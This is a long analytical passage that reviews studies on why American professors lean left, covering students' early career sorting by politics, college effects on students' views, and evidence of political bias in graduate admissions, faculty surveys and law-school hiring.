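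Students may also misjudge the job. Maranto and Woessner point out that the typical professor earned $78,000 in 2009 and had flexible hours that suit parents. If conservatives stay away because they think professors are poorly paid and the job is bad for families, part of the cause is academia's reputation for pay and family life rather than for politics.

In the AAUP article, Woessner adds that left-leaning students were already far more interested in a doctorate when they arrived at college. This counts against Balch's argument that bright conservatives give up on academia after four years of watching how professors behave. Their experience on campus could widen the gap, but it can't have created it.

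### The career plans of 9.5 million students

The largest study of first-year students confirms that political differences in career plans appear early. *The Politics of Aspiration* (Keskintürk, 2026) used HERI's surveys of 9.5 million people who entered American colleges between 1976 and 2010. The students, aged 16 to 20, answered before classes began. They chose an intended career from a list and placed themselves on a five-point political scale. Keskintürk grouped the careers into 41 occupations and the political answers into liberal, moderate and conservative.

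In the 2005–2010 surveys, students who wanted to become college teachers were among the most liberal, along with those who wanted to go into art, writing, social work or the foreign service. Students who planned to join the military, the clergy or protective services such as the police leaned most clearly to the right. Aspiring engineers and business executives were close to evenly split.

To measure the whole pattern at once, Keskintürk used mutual information, which is the amount that knowing a student's politics reduces our uncertainty about his or her intended career. For every combination of politics and career, the calculation compares the actual share of students with the share we would expect if the two were unrelated:

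> mutual information = sum over all combinations of: actual share × log(actual share ÷ expected share)

In a simple example, half of students are liberal and half conservative, and half want to teach and half want to be engineers. If politics made no difference, each of the four combinations would contain 25% of students, and the mutual information between politics and career choice would be zero. If 60% of liberals and 40% of conservatives wanted to teach, it would be 0.02. If the shares were 70% and 30%, it would be 0.08. Doubling the gap from 20 to 40 points therefore makes the mutual information about four times as large.

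The numbers mean little by themselves, so Keskintürk compared sorting by politics with sorting by other characteristics in 2010.

| Political sorting as a share of sorting by | All students | Liberals and conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 22% | 30% |
| Race | 71% | 98% |
| Parents' education | 97% | 130% |
| Parents' income | 77% | 106% |

Politics therefore predicts career plans slightly less well than race does. The 71% figure depends partly on the method, and two adjusted versions of the measure put it at 90% and 96%. Sorting by gender is much stronger than sorting by politics on every version, but the 22% figure overstates the difference because the measure grows roughly with the square of the gap. If the groups were similar in size, political gaps would be nearly half the size of gender gaps.

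Political sorting across all students hardly changed between the mid-1970s and 2010, but sorting between liberals and conservatives alone nearly doubled. Some of that increase may come from students choosing political labels that match their opinions more closely than before, since opinions on specific issues mostly did not become better predictors of career plans.

Keskintürk then tested what might explain the pattern. He predicted each student's politics from other characteristics, calculated how much sorting those predictions alone would produce, and subtracted it from the total. Sex, race, religious upbringing, home county, and parents' education, income and occupations together explained little of the sorting. Adding high-school grades explained only slightly more.

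The student's college explained much more, and the intended major explained more still. Together they accounted for most of the sorting, although politics still predicted career plans among students at the same college with the same intended major. The result for majors is less informative than it looks, because students named a major and a career on the same form. Someone who has decided to become a social worker will probably list social work as their major, so the major may be another record of the career choice.

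### Is ideology a luxury good?

Political sorting was two to three times as strong among students from the richest tenth of families as among those from the poorest tenth. Given how sorting was measured, this very roughly means the gaps in career plans between students with different politics were 1.4 to 1.7 times as large.

Keskintürk suggests that a job's political fit is a luxury good, something people give more weight to as they become better off. In his model, students weigh a job's pay, prestige and conditions against how well its political reputation matches their own views. Students with rich parents can give that match more weight than students who need a secure income. If he is right, political typing affects well-off students most.

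A simpler explanation is that rich liberals and rich conservatives want different things from work. In surveys from 1989 and 1990, students rated 13 features of a career, and conservatives valued high earnings more than liberals did. The gap was 0.07 standard deviations at the bottom of the income scale and 0.45 at the top. This also complicates the earlier evidence against money as an explanation, because the average difference between liberals and conservatives can be small even when the difference among the rich is large.

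But when Keskintürk adjusted for all 13 ratings, political sorting fell at every income level and the difference between rich and poor students barely changed. So what students said they wanted from a job doesn't explain why political sorting is stronger among the rich. The difference also remained when he left out students who planned to follow a parent's occupation and when he adjusted for the father's education.

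He acknowledges that he can't rule out two other explanations. Richer students may know more about the politics of different jobs, or they may see more careers as realistic options. Either could make their choices look more political even if they cared no more about political fit than poorer students. The difference is also an average over 41 occupations, so it may not hold for college teaching.

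Another problem is that students reported their politics and their plans at the same time, so someone who had already decided to become a professor might have started to think like one before arriving at college. Keskintürk replies that this wouldn't explain why sorting is stronger among richer students. The reply is only partly convincing, because if richer students know more about the politics of different jobs, they would also find it easier to adopt the matching views.

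The sample also has limits: colleges chose whether to take part, people who didn't go to college are missing, and the data end in 2010. Keskintürk expects political fit to matter less to young people outside college, who have fewer options and less money.

### Taste, reputation or expected hostility

Only about 0.5% of the first-year students, or roughly 45,000 of the 9.5 million, named college teaching as their planned career. Among seniors, 13% were considering a PhD, which suggests that many people become interested in advanced study later, but many of them will never start a doctorate, finish it or get an academic job. Add Health comes closer to the career because its participants had enrolled, but its later wave ended before most of them could have become professors.

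Keskintürk did compare students' plans with the working population. Across occupations, the politics of students who wanted a job in 2010 correlated at 0.9 with the party registration of people doing that job in 2012, so the jobs that attracted conservative students were mostly the ones with Republican workers. However, a correlation shows only that the two sets of figures rise and fall together. It could still be 0.9 if every occupation's workers were twice as politically lopsided as the students who hoped to join them, and hiring or the job itself could have caused the difference.

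Early sorting is also consistent with either typing or a difference in taste. In the simple model of reputation, liberals would be twice as likely as conservatives to want a PhD if they liked the work twice as much and current professors' politics had no effect (*a* = 2 and *k* = 0). The same would be true if both groups liked the work equally and reputation had a moderate effect (*a* = 1 and *k* of about 0.44, with 4.8 liberal professors for every conservative). These studies didn't measure what students believed about professors' politics, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

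Expected hostility could also produce the same pattern. Wood and Balch both think conservatives stay away because they expect to be unwelcome. Wood accepts that self-selection is the main way a liberal faculty stays liberal, but he compares this finding to saying that people queue outside a cinema because they want to see the film. Gross told Jaschik that staying away from an "unwelcoming" profession "is still a self-selection story, as opposed to an exclusion story".

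First-year students have hardly met any professors, so Wood's argument can explain their plans only if their fear of hostility comes from what they have heard, whether or not that is true.

Later experience can still affect which field a conservative chooses. As a sophomore, Woessner took an introductory sociology course from a Marxist. She noticed him wince when she criticized Reagan's economic policies and invited him to defend them. He thought she listened fairly, but he decided sociology was an ideological minefield, never took another course in it, and became a political scientist.

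## Does university study change political views?

Students' career plans already differ by politics before classes begin, but college could widen the difference. The indoctrination claim is that left-wing professors convert students to their views. If this is true, universities produce the liberal graduates they later recruit from, and socialisation explains more of the faculty's skew than studies of early career plans suggest. The claim has also influenced policy. Baum and colleagues note that Florida and Ohio have restricted what public universities may teach.

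On average, students do move left during college. The disagreement is over how much of this college causes, and whether professors are responsible.

### The early studies

In a 2008 study, the political scientists Mack Mariani and Gordon Hewitt, one a Republican and the other a Democrat, used HERI surveys to follow students at private colleges from their first year to their last. Inside Higher Ed reported that the share on the left rose from 24.9% in 1999 to 32.7% in 2003. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2009), 57% of students didn't change position, 27% moved left and 16% moved right. Students at colleges with more liberal faculties moved no further left than students elsewhere.

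Mariani and Hewitt thought students were mostly catching up with their age group, since 34.0% of all Americans aged 18 to 24 were on the left. The Tech (2008) reported that a second study, by Woessner and Kelly-Woessner, also attributed the change to general trends among young people. That explanation now looks doubtful. The economists Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025) found in *Changing Minds* that young adults without a college education keep roughly the same politics between 18 and 30, with a slight shift towards conservatism.

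Comparing colleges could also miss an effect that professors have everywhere. Most faculties lean left, so if they all moved their students by the same amount, no college would stand out.

Mariani warned in National Review against reading too much into the result. He and Hewitt had found no link between professors' and students' politics, but they hadn't studied what professors do in class. He also agreed with the economist Daniel Klein that a one-sided faculty has a drawback even if it doesn't change students' politics, because students may graduate knowing nothing about thinkers such as Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman.

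Woessner and Kelly-Woessner later wrote *The Still Divided Academy* with Stanley Rothman, using a survey of 4,000 people, including 1,600 students, according to The American Conservative. Woessner continued to doubt the indoctrination claim, and he and Robert Maranto argued that students' views shift only slightly in four years. Wood rejected their conclusion in *Yes, Campus Indoctrination Is Real*. Surveys of average change couldn't settle the disagreement, because the size of a shift doesn't show whether professors caused it.

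### The same course with a different instructor

Baum and colleagues were better able to isolate the instructor's influence by linking transcripts to voter records for 43,321 students who entered one selective state flagship between 2010 and 2018. Among the 5,646 students who had also answered a political survey more than once, the liberal share rose from 61% to 69% during college. About a fifth of this group changed political category, and nearly three-quarters of those who did moved left.

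Liberal students choose more courses taught by Democrats, so simply comparing students who had many Democratic instructors with students who had few would be misleading. The timing suggests that students' views changed before their course choices did. While their views were changing, students who moved left and students who moved right took almost the same share of their courses with Democrats (49.9% and 50.0%). A gap appeared only afterwards, when those who had moved left took a share about two percentage points higher.

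The researchers therefore compared students who took the same course in different semesters, under instructors with different politics. They used introductory and intermediate courses, which students often have to take in a fixed order. Most courses had only one section per semester, so a student who wanted a different instructor would usually have had to wait. Students who took a course with a Democrat had the same politics on arrival as those who took it with someone else.

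Before any adjustment, each course with a Democratic instructor went with a 0.60-point higher chance of being a Democrat at the end of college. Among students taking the same course, the difference was only 0.04 points. After the researchers also adjusted for students' earlier politics and for other traits of students and instructors, it was −0.12 points. The number of such courses typically varied by about 3.2 from student to student, so the effect of a typical difference in exposure is:

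> 3.2 courses × −0.12 points per course = about −0.4 points

This estimate is too small to distinguish from zero, and it is precise enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a rise of more than 0.46 points, or about 22 extra Democrats in each entering class.

Even if the average effect is zero, there could be an effect on the students who are easiest to persuade. For students who arrived as moderates, the estimated effect was a rise of 2.6 points, but this could easily be due to chance and would explain only about 8% of their movement towards the Democrats. In the humanities and social sciences, Democratic instructors seemed to make students slightly more likely to become Republicans. That result mostly disappeared when the researchers included advanced courses, so it is weak evidence of a backlash.

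They also searched 435,000 course descriptions for phrases about topics such as racism, feminism and LGBTQ issues. Democratic instructors mentioned these topics about as often as others teaching the same course. But departments added more courses on these topics when their students became more liberal. This suggests that student demand affects the curriculum more than the instructor's party does, though course descriptions can't show how an instructor talks about a topic.

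This method can't detect an influence that all instructors of a course share. If introductory sociology moved students five points to the left no matter who taught it, the estimated effect of having a Democratic instructor would still be zero.

### A different field of study

Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer studied the effect of a whole field of study. They used HERI surveys of about 300,000 students at 477 colleges, who reported their political views on entry and again at graduation. The table shows how much the share of students on the left grew in each group of majors, and the economists' estimate of the major's own effect. The estimates are in standard deviations (SD), which express a difference relative to how widely students' views vary. For comparison, men's and women's views differed by 0.14 SD when they entered college.

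| Major | Rise in share on the left during college | Estimated effect, compared with natural sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 10.7 points | 0.09 SD to the left |
| Humanities and arts | 10.5 points | 0.09 SD to the left |
| Natural sciences | 8.1 points | (comparison group) |
| Engineering and mathematics | 6.0 points | 0.06 SD to the right |
| Health and education | 5.3 points | 0.06 SD to the right |
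| Business and economics | 2.4 points | 0.14 SD to the right |

Economics and business students also moved slightly left during college. They are described as moving right only because science students moved further left. The economists estimate that if every student had majored in economics or business, the average leftward shift would have almost disappeared.

To estimate the effects, they compared students who had given similar answers on entry about their politics, policy opinions, life goals and intended major:

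> politics at graduation = effect of the major + what the entry answers predict + differences between colleges and years + everything else

The estimate could be wrong if something unmeasured affects both students' choice of major and their politics. For example, a student who was already becoming more liberal might switch to sociology for that reason, and the change would be counted as an effect of sociology. The economists compared such a hidden factor with students' original politics. If it predicted final politics equally well, it would have to be about 165 times as closely related to choice of major to reverse the result.

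That makes it hard to explain the whole pattern by selection, but the size of the effects is less certain. Humanities students, for example, were an estimated 4 points more likely to end up on the left than comparable science students, but the table shows a gap of only 2.4 points in how much the two groups actually moved. The rest of the estimated gap comes from adjusting for the students' starting views, so it depends on that adjustment being right.

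The economists also looked at 104 colleges that had suddenly expanded business and economics. The share of students majoring in these fields rose by about 4 points, and graduates' average politics moved 0.05 standard deviations to the right. The politics of incoming students did not change, which suggests that the expansion caused the shift.

However, the shift is surprisingly large. Choosing business or economics over the humanities or social sciences shifts views by an estimated 0.22 SD, so moving 4% of students should change the average by less than 0.01 SD. The economists note that other students may also have taken more business courses. Chance may have contributed too, since the margin of error runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.09. The expansions are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

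The changes also fit what the fields teach. Economics and business students moved right mainly on economic questions such as taxes and health care, while the humanities and social sciences moved students left mostly on cultural questions. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Education and Political Attitudes*, suggest that fields train people to explain social problems differently. A sociology student learns to look for the circumstances behind poverty, while a business student hears more about individual choices. In surveys from the United States and ten European countries, they found that people from fields concerned with human culture and communication held more liberal views on redistribution, immigration and the environment. Respondents answered only once, so the surveys alone can't separate the effect of a field from people's reasons for choosing it.

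### Where the two studies still disagree

The main results of the two studies are compatible. Whether a Republican or a Democrat teaches an economics course may make no difference to students' political views, while taking a degree in sociology instead of economics does. This counts against the idea that professors convert students to their own party. It is still consistent with a milder indoctrination claim, that the subject matter of some fields moves students left, as long as one accepts that other fields keep students from moving left.

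The studies are harder to reconcile on faculty ideology. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer found that humanities students whose department was one standard deviation more liberal graduated 0.08 standard deviations further left. The figure was 0.07 in the social sciences, and there was no clear effect in other fields. Baum and colleagues found no leftward effect of Democratic instructors, even in the humanities and social sciences. At the flagship university they studied, the majors with the most Democratic instructors weren't the ones where students moved furthest left.

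One possible reason is that liberal departments have, over many years, chosen different required courses and readings, which their conservative instructors also teach. But these departments may also differ in ways the economists didn't measure. Among all entering students, those heading for more liberal departments were already somewhat more liberal, although this was not true of the smaller group used for the main result.

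The economists also did not observe teaching. They inferred its influence from the faculty result and because they found little sign that classmates or expected earnings explained the effects. The evidence that field of study affects political views is therefore stronger than the evidence that liberal faculty are the reason.

Studies also disagree about whether peers influence students' politics. Baum and colleagues found that when the liberal share of a student's classmates was 10 percentage points higher, the student was 0.5 points more likely to end up a Democrat. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer compared cohorts in the same programme at the same college and found no effect of having more liberal peers. They estimated that peers could account for at most about 6% of the difference between majors.

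Part of this disagreement may come from who counts as a peer. A programme's whole entering cohort includes many people a student barely knows, and neither study measured the politics of close friends or roommates. Peers could also move students left in every major, which would help explain the general shift during college but not why some majors shift more than others.

### What selective colleges change

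*Education and Partisanship* (Firoozi, 2026) gives more support to the idea that peers influence students' political views. The University of California used to give an admissions advantage to students in the top 4% of their high school class. Students just above and below the cutoff had almost the same grades, but those above it were more likely to attend a highly selective campus. Firoozi matched about 250,000 applicants from 2007 to 2011 with their later voter records.

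Each expected year at a highly selective campus lowered the chance of being a registered Republican by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points. The largest increase was in registration without a party. Most students who gained a place would otherwise have gone to a less selective four-year college, so this is mainly the effect of attending a more selective college.

A selective campus changes a student's classmates, professors, courses and living arrangements at once, so the admissions rule alone can't show which of them matters. In a survey of 1,105 of the applicants, students rated friends and family as more important political influences than professors. Professors at the selective campuses were more liberal than those at less selective ones, but they cared less about shaping students' values and more about research. Firoozi concludes that peers are the main cause and that careers after college play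 a smaller part.

Students' own accounts are limited evidence because people may not know what changed their minds. Firoozi also accepts that students at selective campuses may take more academic and fewer career-focused courses, which could affect their politics in the way Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer describe.

Another result suggests that education can make people less likely to register as Republicans without persuasion by professors. Firoozi estimates that when school-leaving laws kept would-be dropouts in high school for an extra year, they became 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points less likely to register as Republicans later. Many of them probably never had a professor.

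Sorting can add to any of these effects, because liberal students more often choose fields that move people left. Graduates then end up further apart politically than they were on entry. In Katie Couric Media's *Why College Campuses Have Become So Politically Divided*, Neil Gross says students now also use politics to choose colleges, classes and friends. He bases this on interviews with 100 students and recent graduates for a 2026 book. If he is right, students eligible to apply for a doctorate in sociology may already be well to the left of those eligible to apply for one in economics.

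### From undergraduates to professors

These studies all stop before an academic career begins, but they give a rough idea of how much college could contribute to the faculty's skew. When the liberal share rises from 61% to 69%, the odds of being liberal rise from 1.56 to 2.23, a factor of about 1.4. The national surveys that Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer used give almost the same factor.

By Posner's figures, professors and the public differ by a factor of about 3.6. Even if college caused the entire undergraduate shift, a factor of about 2.6 would remain unexplained. College probably explains less of the gap than this calculation implies, because the public also includes many graduates who went through the same shift.

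There is much less evidence about doctoral training. In the Add Health study, more doctoral students moved left than right, but people outside graduate school also moved left. Social pressure is one possible cause. Marginal Revolution's *Are economic graduate students conservative?* (2005) describes economics students at Ivy League universities as eager to fit in and likely to find being a Republican embarrassing. That is one observer's impression, and such pressure might change which party people admit to supporting without changing their opinions.

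Advanced training can affect experienced professionals, at least when it teaches a particular way of thinking. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer cite a 2025 study in which federal judges who attended courses in law and economics later made more economically conservative decisions.

Among registered voters, Baum and colleagues found that tenured faculty were 6 percentage points more likely to be Democrats than assistant professors. This could mean that academic life moves people left, but it could equally mean that older professors belong to a more Democratic generation, or that Democrats are more likely to stay and get tenure. Following the same people over time is more informative. The records that Chin and colleagues used allow this for one state's professors, but they begin once people are on the payroll, so they can't show changes during the doctorate.

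## Do universities turn conservatives away?

College and graduate training seem to explain only part of why professors lean left, so selection by gatekeepers could still matter a great deal. The best-known experiment on graduate admissions found no significant bias. Yet many professors say in surveys that they would hold a candidate's conservatism against them, and conservative law professors work at lower-ranked schools than liberals with similar records. These results can all be true because they concern different career stages and different kinds of behaviour.

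### Emails from fictitious students

In an audit study, researchers send real decision-makers fictitious applications or enquiries that match except for one trait. Ethan Fosse, Neil Gross and Joseph Ma ran one on graduate programmes, which later appeared as a chapter in Gross and Simmons (2014), *Professors and their politics*. According to Inside Higher Ed, they posed as undergraduates about to apply for a doctorate and wrote to the directors of graduate study in top departments of sociology, political science, economics, history and English.

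Each director received two emails from students with similar academic records. One didn't mention politics, and the other said the student had worked for either Barack Obama's or John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. The second email called this work "quite a learning experience" (quoted in Wood, *A Flawed Experiment*) so that directors wouldn't think the student was unsure about an academic career.

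Independent raters with differing politics then scored how often and how quickly the directors replied, how much information they gave, and how warm and enthusiastic they sounded. The researchers also used plagiarism software to look for stock phrases, since a form letter is little evidence of what a director thinks of a student. The Obama emails got slightly more replies, and slightly faster ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. In *US academics may be left-leaning but they're steering a middle course*, Reisz (2013) quotes Gross's conclusion that most social scientists and humanists in leading departments work hard to keep their politics out of such evaluations.

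How much bias the experiment could have missed depends on its size. A review of Gross's book in Minding the Campus, also called *Why are professors liberal?*, says that the emails went to the top 75 programmes, which could mean 75 in each field or 75 altogether. Suppose that half the directors read about each candidate and that 70% replied, which is an invented figure. The margin of error on the difference in reply rates would then be:

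> 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ number of directors per candidate)

The margin would be about 9 percentage points with 75 programmes in each of five fields (about 188 directors per candidate), or about 21 points with 75 programmes in total. The experiment could therefore have detected widespread shunning of conservatives, but probably not a bias of a few points.

Gross thinks an email is a good place to look for bias. He argues in Robbins's *Study Finds No Anti-Conservative Discrimination in Graduate School* that people discriminate more when they can get away with it, and that bias tends to appear in quick decisions. Similar experiments have detected other biases among academics. For *What Happens Before?*, Milkman, Akinola and Chugh (2015) wrote to more than 6,500 professors as fictitious prospective doctoral students, using names that suggested different races and sexes. The professors' replies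 showed discrimination against women and minorities.

However, that experiment was much larger, and a name is harder to overlook than a line about a campaign. It also involved asking individual professors to spend time on a meeting, whereas a director of graduate study has good reason to be friendly to everyone. Patheos' *A Partial Review of “Why are Professors Liberal”* (2013), written by a graduate adviser, explains that advisers want as many applicants as possible. The adviser also admits to skimming such emails and might not have noticed the campaign.

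Most critics think bias would appear later. Wood expects it when admissions committees vote, because directors discourage only people who are obviously unqualified. Paul Peterson, a professor of government at Harvard, told Robbins that getting an encouraging letter is easy compared with getting a job, and that getting tenure is harder still. Fosse, Gross and Ma accept that they didn't test the admissions decision, because they had ethical and practical doubts about a more elaborate deception.

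Critics also object to the choice of McCain, whom few American conservatives regard as one of their own. The researchers thought most professors would see him as on the right, especially with Sarah Palin as his running mate. They avoided George W. Bush because, if academics were as hostile to conservatives as some people claim, directors might have doubted that the email was real. Wood replies that the researchers had to assume a strong bias to make their test for bias believable. That is a little unfair, since they needed an email that directors would believe whether or not the bias existed. But he is right that the result applies only to a mild sign of conservatism, and the researchers say they might have found more bias if the student had worked for Bush or planned to do conservative research.

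A student's planned research may matter more than which politician the student has worked for. According to the Minding the Campus review, most professors don't mind if a student has worked for Republicans, but they insist on shared research interests, and left-wing ideas often shape those interests. Fosse, Gross and Ma gave all their students interests that suited the department, so their experiment couldn't detect this kind of exclusion. In a footnote that Wood quotes, they acknowledge that many leading approaches in the social sciences and humanities conflict with some conservative ideas. They think it is unclear whether marking down a scholar who rejects those approaches is political bias or ordinary scholarly judgement. The same question arises when an economics department turns away a Marxist.

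Julie Posselt, an education researcher, observed the stage the audit study left out by sitting in on doctoral admissions in six highly ranked departments at three universities. *New Book Provides Evidence Of Academic Bias Against Christians*, a Daily Caller News Foundation article about her book, reports that some academics discounted applicants from religious colleges, in one case because of a supposed link to the Koch brothers, who fund conservative causes. But a conservative outlet picked these examples from a whole book, so they don't show how often this happens.

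An experiment on undergraduate enquiries did find a preference that may be political. Economists emailed college admissions staff and varied whether the sender's signature listed pronouns, such as "she/her". The Heritage Foundation's *College Admissions Officers Use Pronouns to Give Preferences to Liberals, Study Finds* reports that staff favoured senders who listed pronouns, whichever ones they used, and that the economists concluded that colleges prefer progressive applicants. Pronouns are a less direct signal of politics than campaign work, because staff might also read them as a sign of courtesy or familiarity with campus customs. Admissions staff also don't choose future professors, unlike the directors in the audit study.

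### What professors say they would do

Surveys can cover decisions that are hard to observe, but the answers are about hypothetical cases. For *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*, Inbar and Lammers (2012) contacted all 1,939 people on the mailing list of a large society for social and personality psychologists, and 292 (about 15%) answered the survey on discrimination. They rated how willing they would be to treat conservatives worse, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"), with 4 meaning "somewhat".

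About one in six psychologists surveyed said a conservative perspective would count at least somewhat against a paper they were reviewing. A similar share said they would be reluctant to invite a conservative colleague to a symposium, and one in four said a conservative perspective would count against a grant application. For hiring, according to the National Association of Scholars' *Study Finds Conservative Professors Are Justified in Fears of Discrimination*, 37.5% were at least somewhat inclined to vote for the liberal if two candidates were equally qualified. The more liberal the respondents were, the more willing they were to discriminate, and this link was strongest for hiring.

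Conservatives also reported a more hostile climate, averaging 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for moderates and 1.9 for liberals. But only 6% of respondents called themselves conservative overall, so the conservative average comes from fewer than 20 people.

*Multifaceted Problems* (2012), a critique in the same issue of the journal, objects to the sampling, the context of the questions and the lack of control conditions. The lack of controls matters because the survey asked about discrimination against conservatives but not against liberals. Some respondents might mark down any paper with an obvious political slant, left or right, and their answers would look like hostility to conservatives.

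The Thompson Center's *Study finds conservative viewpoints face asymmetric treatment across hiring and campus climate* reports a survey of faculty at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The survey compared how professors judged job candidates who had expressed conservative or liberal views on various policy topics. On the topic with the largest gap, professors were 38 percentage points more likely to penalise a conservative view than a liberal one. The typical gap was smaller, but a general objection to candidates who express political views can't explain the difference.

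The Wisconsin survey also asked professors about their own experience. Liberals voiced controversial opinions more often, but conservatives who did so were substantially more likely to report consequences, such as a warning from an administrator. These reports are closer to observed behaviour than answers about a hypothetical vote, but they are still professors' own accounts. The comparison also relies on a small number of conservatives, who made up fewer than one in ten of the faculty.

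Earlier, the sociologist George Yancey had asked academics how various facts about a job candidate would affect their support for hiring that person. Wood reports in *Preferred Colleagues* that 28.7% of sociologists would be less supportive of a Republican, 39.1% of an evangelical Christian and 41.2% of a member of the National Rifle Association. Across the disciplines Yancey surveyed, bias was weakest among physical scientists, and bias against some kinds of Christians was stronger than bias against political conservatives. The audit study did not test for this religious bias, because a student who had worked for McCain gave no hint of being devout.

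These minorities could have a large or small effect on hiring, depending on how departments make decisions. Wood spent more than two decades as a university administrator and says that search committees usually try to reach a consensus, so one strong objection can sink a candidate. Suppose a sociology department picks a committee of five at random. The chance that at least one member would be less supportive of a Republican is:

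> 1 − (1 − 0.287)^5 = 82%

The chance that at least three of the five members would hold this bias is only about 15%. A bias held by a little over a quarter of professors could therefore affect most searches where a single member can block a candidate, but few where the majority decides. The chance that at least one member is biased probably overstates actual rejections, because being slightly less supportive of a candidate is different from blocking them.

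The surveys could understate bias, because professors may not want to admit to a prejudice, even anonymously. They could also overstate it, because one question describes two equal candidates who differ only in their politics, while a real committee also compares publications, teaching and how well each person fits the post. The surveys are good evidence that a sizeable minority of professors in some fields think it is acceptable to consider a candidate's politics. They are much weaker evidence of how many conservatives have missed out on jobs as a result.

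### Where conservatives end up

If committees act on these preferences, conservatives should end up in worse jobs than liberals with equally good records. Stanley Rothman, Robert Lichter and Neil Nevitte reported this pattern in 2005. According to the summary in *Political Discrimination and Law Professor Hiring* (Phillips, 2019), they surveyed 1,643 professors at 183 four-year colleges. After adjusting for professional achievements and personal characteristics, they found that conservatives and Republicans taught at lower-quality institutions than liberals and Democrats.

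Barry Ames and colleagues disputed the study in a reply the same year. The basic difficulty is that where people work depends on their own preferences as well as on who offered them jobs. A conservative might prefer a religious college, or a town with conservative neighbours, to a more prestigious university. A survey of current jobs doesn't show which offers people turned down.

Phillips looked at one profession in more detail, using the records of 1,766 tenure-track professors whom American law schools hired between 2001 and 2010. Law students judged each professor's politics from CVs, donations and publications, and Phillips combined their judgements with voter registration. About 68% of the professors were liberal, 14% were conservative or libertarian, and 18% were moderate or impossible to classify.

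| New law professors, 2001–2010 | Liberal | Moderate or unknown | Conservative or libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law degree with grade honours | 31% | 29% | 39% |
| Former US Supreme Court clerk | 5.0% | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Average number of articles before hiring | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Women | 48% | 38% | 24% |
| Average rank of the school that hired them | 87 | 101 | 93 |

Conservatives had equal or better credentials but worked at schools ranked about six places lower. Phillips then compared each conservative with the liberals most similar in credentials, sex, minority status and year of graduation. The gap grew to 12 places by one method and 13 by another. The 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 1 to 22 places, so it's fairly clear that conservatives worked at lower-ranked schools than similar liberals, but not how much lower.

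Professors whose politics were moderate or unknown also worked at schools ranked 12 to 13 places below those of comparable liberals. Phillips concludes that law schools favour liberals over everyone else. But if the researchers couldn't identify a professor's politics from a CV, donations, publications and voter registration, a hiring committee would often have struggled too. Either of two other explanations could account for part of the gap without any discrimination. People with visible liberal commitments may also have advantages that the researchers didn't measure, such as better connections or research on more fashionable topics. Or professors at prestigious schools may donate and publish more after they arrive, which would make their politics easier to identify.

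The gap also varied with school rank. In a simpler analysis, which Phillips thinks understates the gap, it was about 3 places among the top 75 schools, disappeared when he expanded the group to the top 100, and was about 7 places across all schools. Two professors at top-75 schools can't be very far apart in the rankings, so the smaller gap there doesn't necessarily mean that elite schools are fairer.

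In law, we also know something about who could have become a professor. Phillips cites a study that applied Adam Bonica's donation scores to lawyers. Conservatives made up 15% of the law professors who had donated, compared with 24% of former clerks in the lower federal courts and 30% of former Supreme Court clerks. The odds of being conservative were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high for the clerks as for the professors. Former clerks are some of the strongest candidates for law teaching, so a lack of qualified conservatives can't explain the difference. Conservative clerks may have preferred to practice law, or law schools may have preferred other candidates.

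A study of law reviews, the student-run journals in which law professors publish, suggests how bias could arise without hostility. Adam Chilton, Jonathan Masur and Kyle Rozema studied 15 leading reviews from 1990 to 2010. By Phillips's account, they found that editors were more likely to choose articles by authors who shared their politics. Judging by citations, editors were also better at spotting good articles from their own side, so they may have chosen more of them because they trusted their judgement of those articles more.

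If hiring committees do the same, a conservative would have more trouble convincing a liberal committee that their work is good, even if no member disliked conservatives. The rank gap could also be misleadingly small, because most of the law reviews' editors were liberal, and a conservative with the same publications as a liberal may have had to write better articles to get them.

### When expected rejection looks like choice

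With so few conservatives in graduate school, Gross argued in the Los Angeles Times, even biased hiring committees would find few to discriminate against. That limits how much the committees could contribute, but they could still contribute a lot. In the Add Health study, 18% of doctoral students were conservative. If universities hired conservatives at half the rate of everyone else, the conservative share of new professors would be:

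> (0.18 × 0.5) ÷ (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82) = about 10%

The 2006 faculty survey yields two figures for the share of professors who are conservative, 9% and 20%. The 9% figure would fit severe discrimination in hiring, while 20% would fit no discrimination, so comparing students with professors can't settle whether universities turn conservatives away.

If Balch is right that conservatives stay away because they expect hostility, researchers have the further problem that these conservatives never apply. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives have doctorates. On each side, 30 people have published two articles and 20 have published three or more. Hiring committees will consider liberals with at least two articles, but conservatives only with at least three. If everyone knows this and applies only if they have enough articles, 50 liberals and 20 conservatives apply. The committees then hire half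 of each group, 25 liberals and 10 conservatives, so a comparison of hiring rates would not reveal the higher standard for conservatives.

In the odds formula, the ratio of application rates is 2.5 and the ratio of acceptance rates is 1, so the whole imbalance looks like self-selection even though a double standard caused all of it. A researcher who compared the acceptance rates of real applicants would wrongly conclude that the committees had been fair.

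An audit study could reveal this double standard, because the experimenters can send an application from a conservative with two articles, even though a real candidate with that record wouldn't bother to apply. But they would have to send it to the committees that apply the standard, not to a director who welcomes enquiries. Another sign would be that the conservatives who get hired have better records than the liberals, as they did in the law schools. But Phillips notes that law schools may have favoured women and minority candidates, who were more often liberal, and this could also explain why the conservatives in his sample had stronger credentials.

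Now suppose that the committees treat everyone equally, but conservatives wrongly believe in the double standard. The same 50 liberals and 20 conservatives apply, and the committees again hire half of each group. An audit study would correctly find no bias. Political typing, or a false rumour, has reduced the number of conservatives who apply, just as real discrimination would. The same could happen in AI safety if sceptics about the danger assumed that nobody would hire them.

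Such expectations are more reasonable for some fields and career stages than for others. A conservative student who reads that more than a third of social psychologists would favour a liberal candidate has some reason to worry about getting a job in social psychology, but the audit study gives little reason to worry about writing to a graduate programme.

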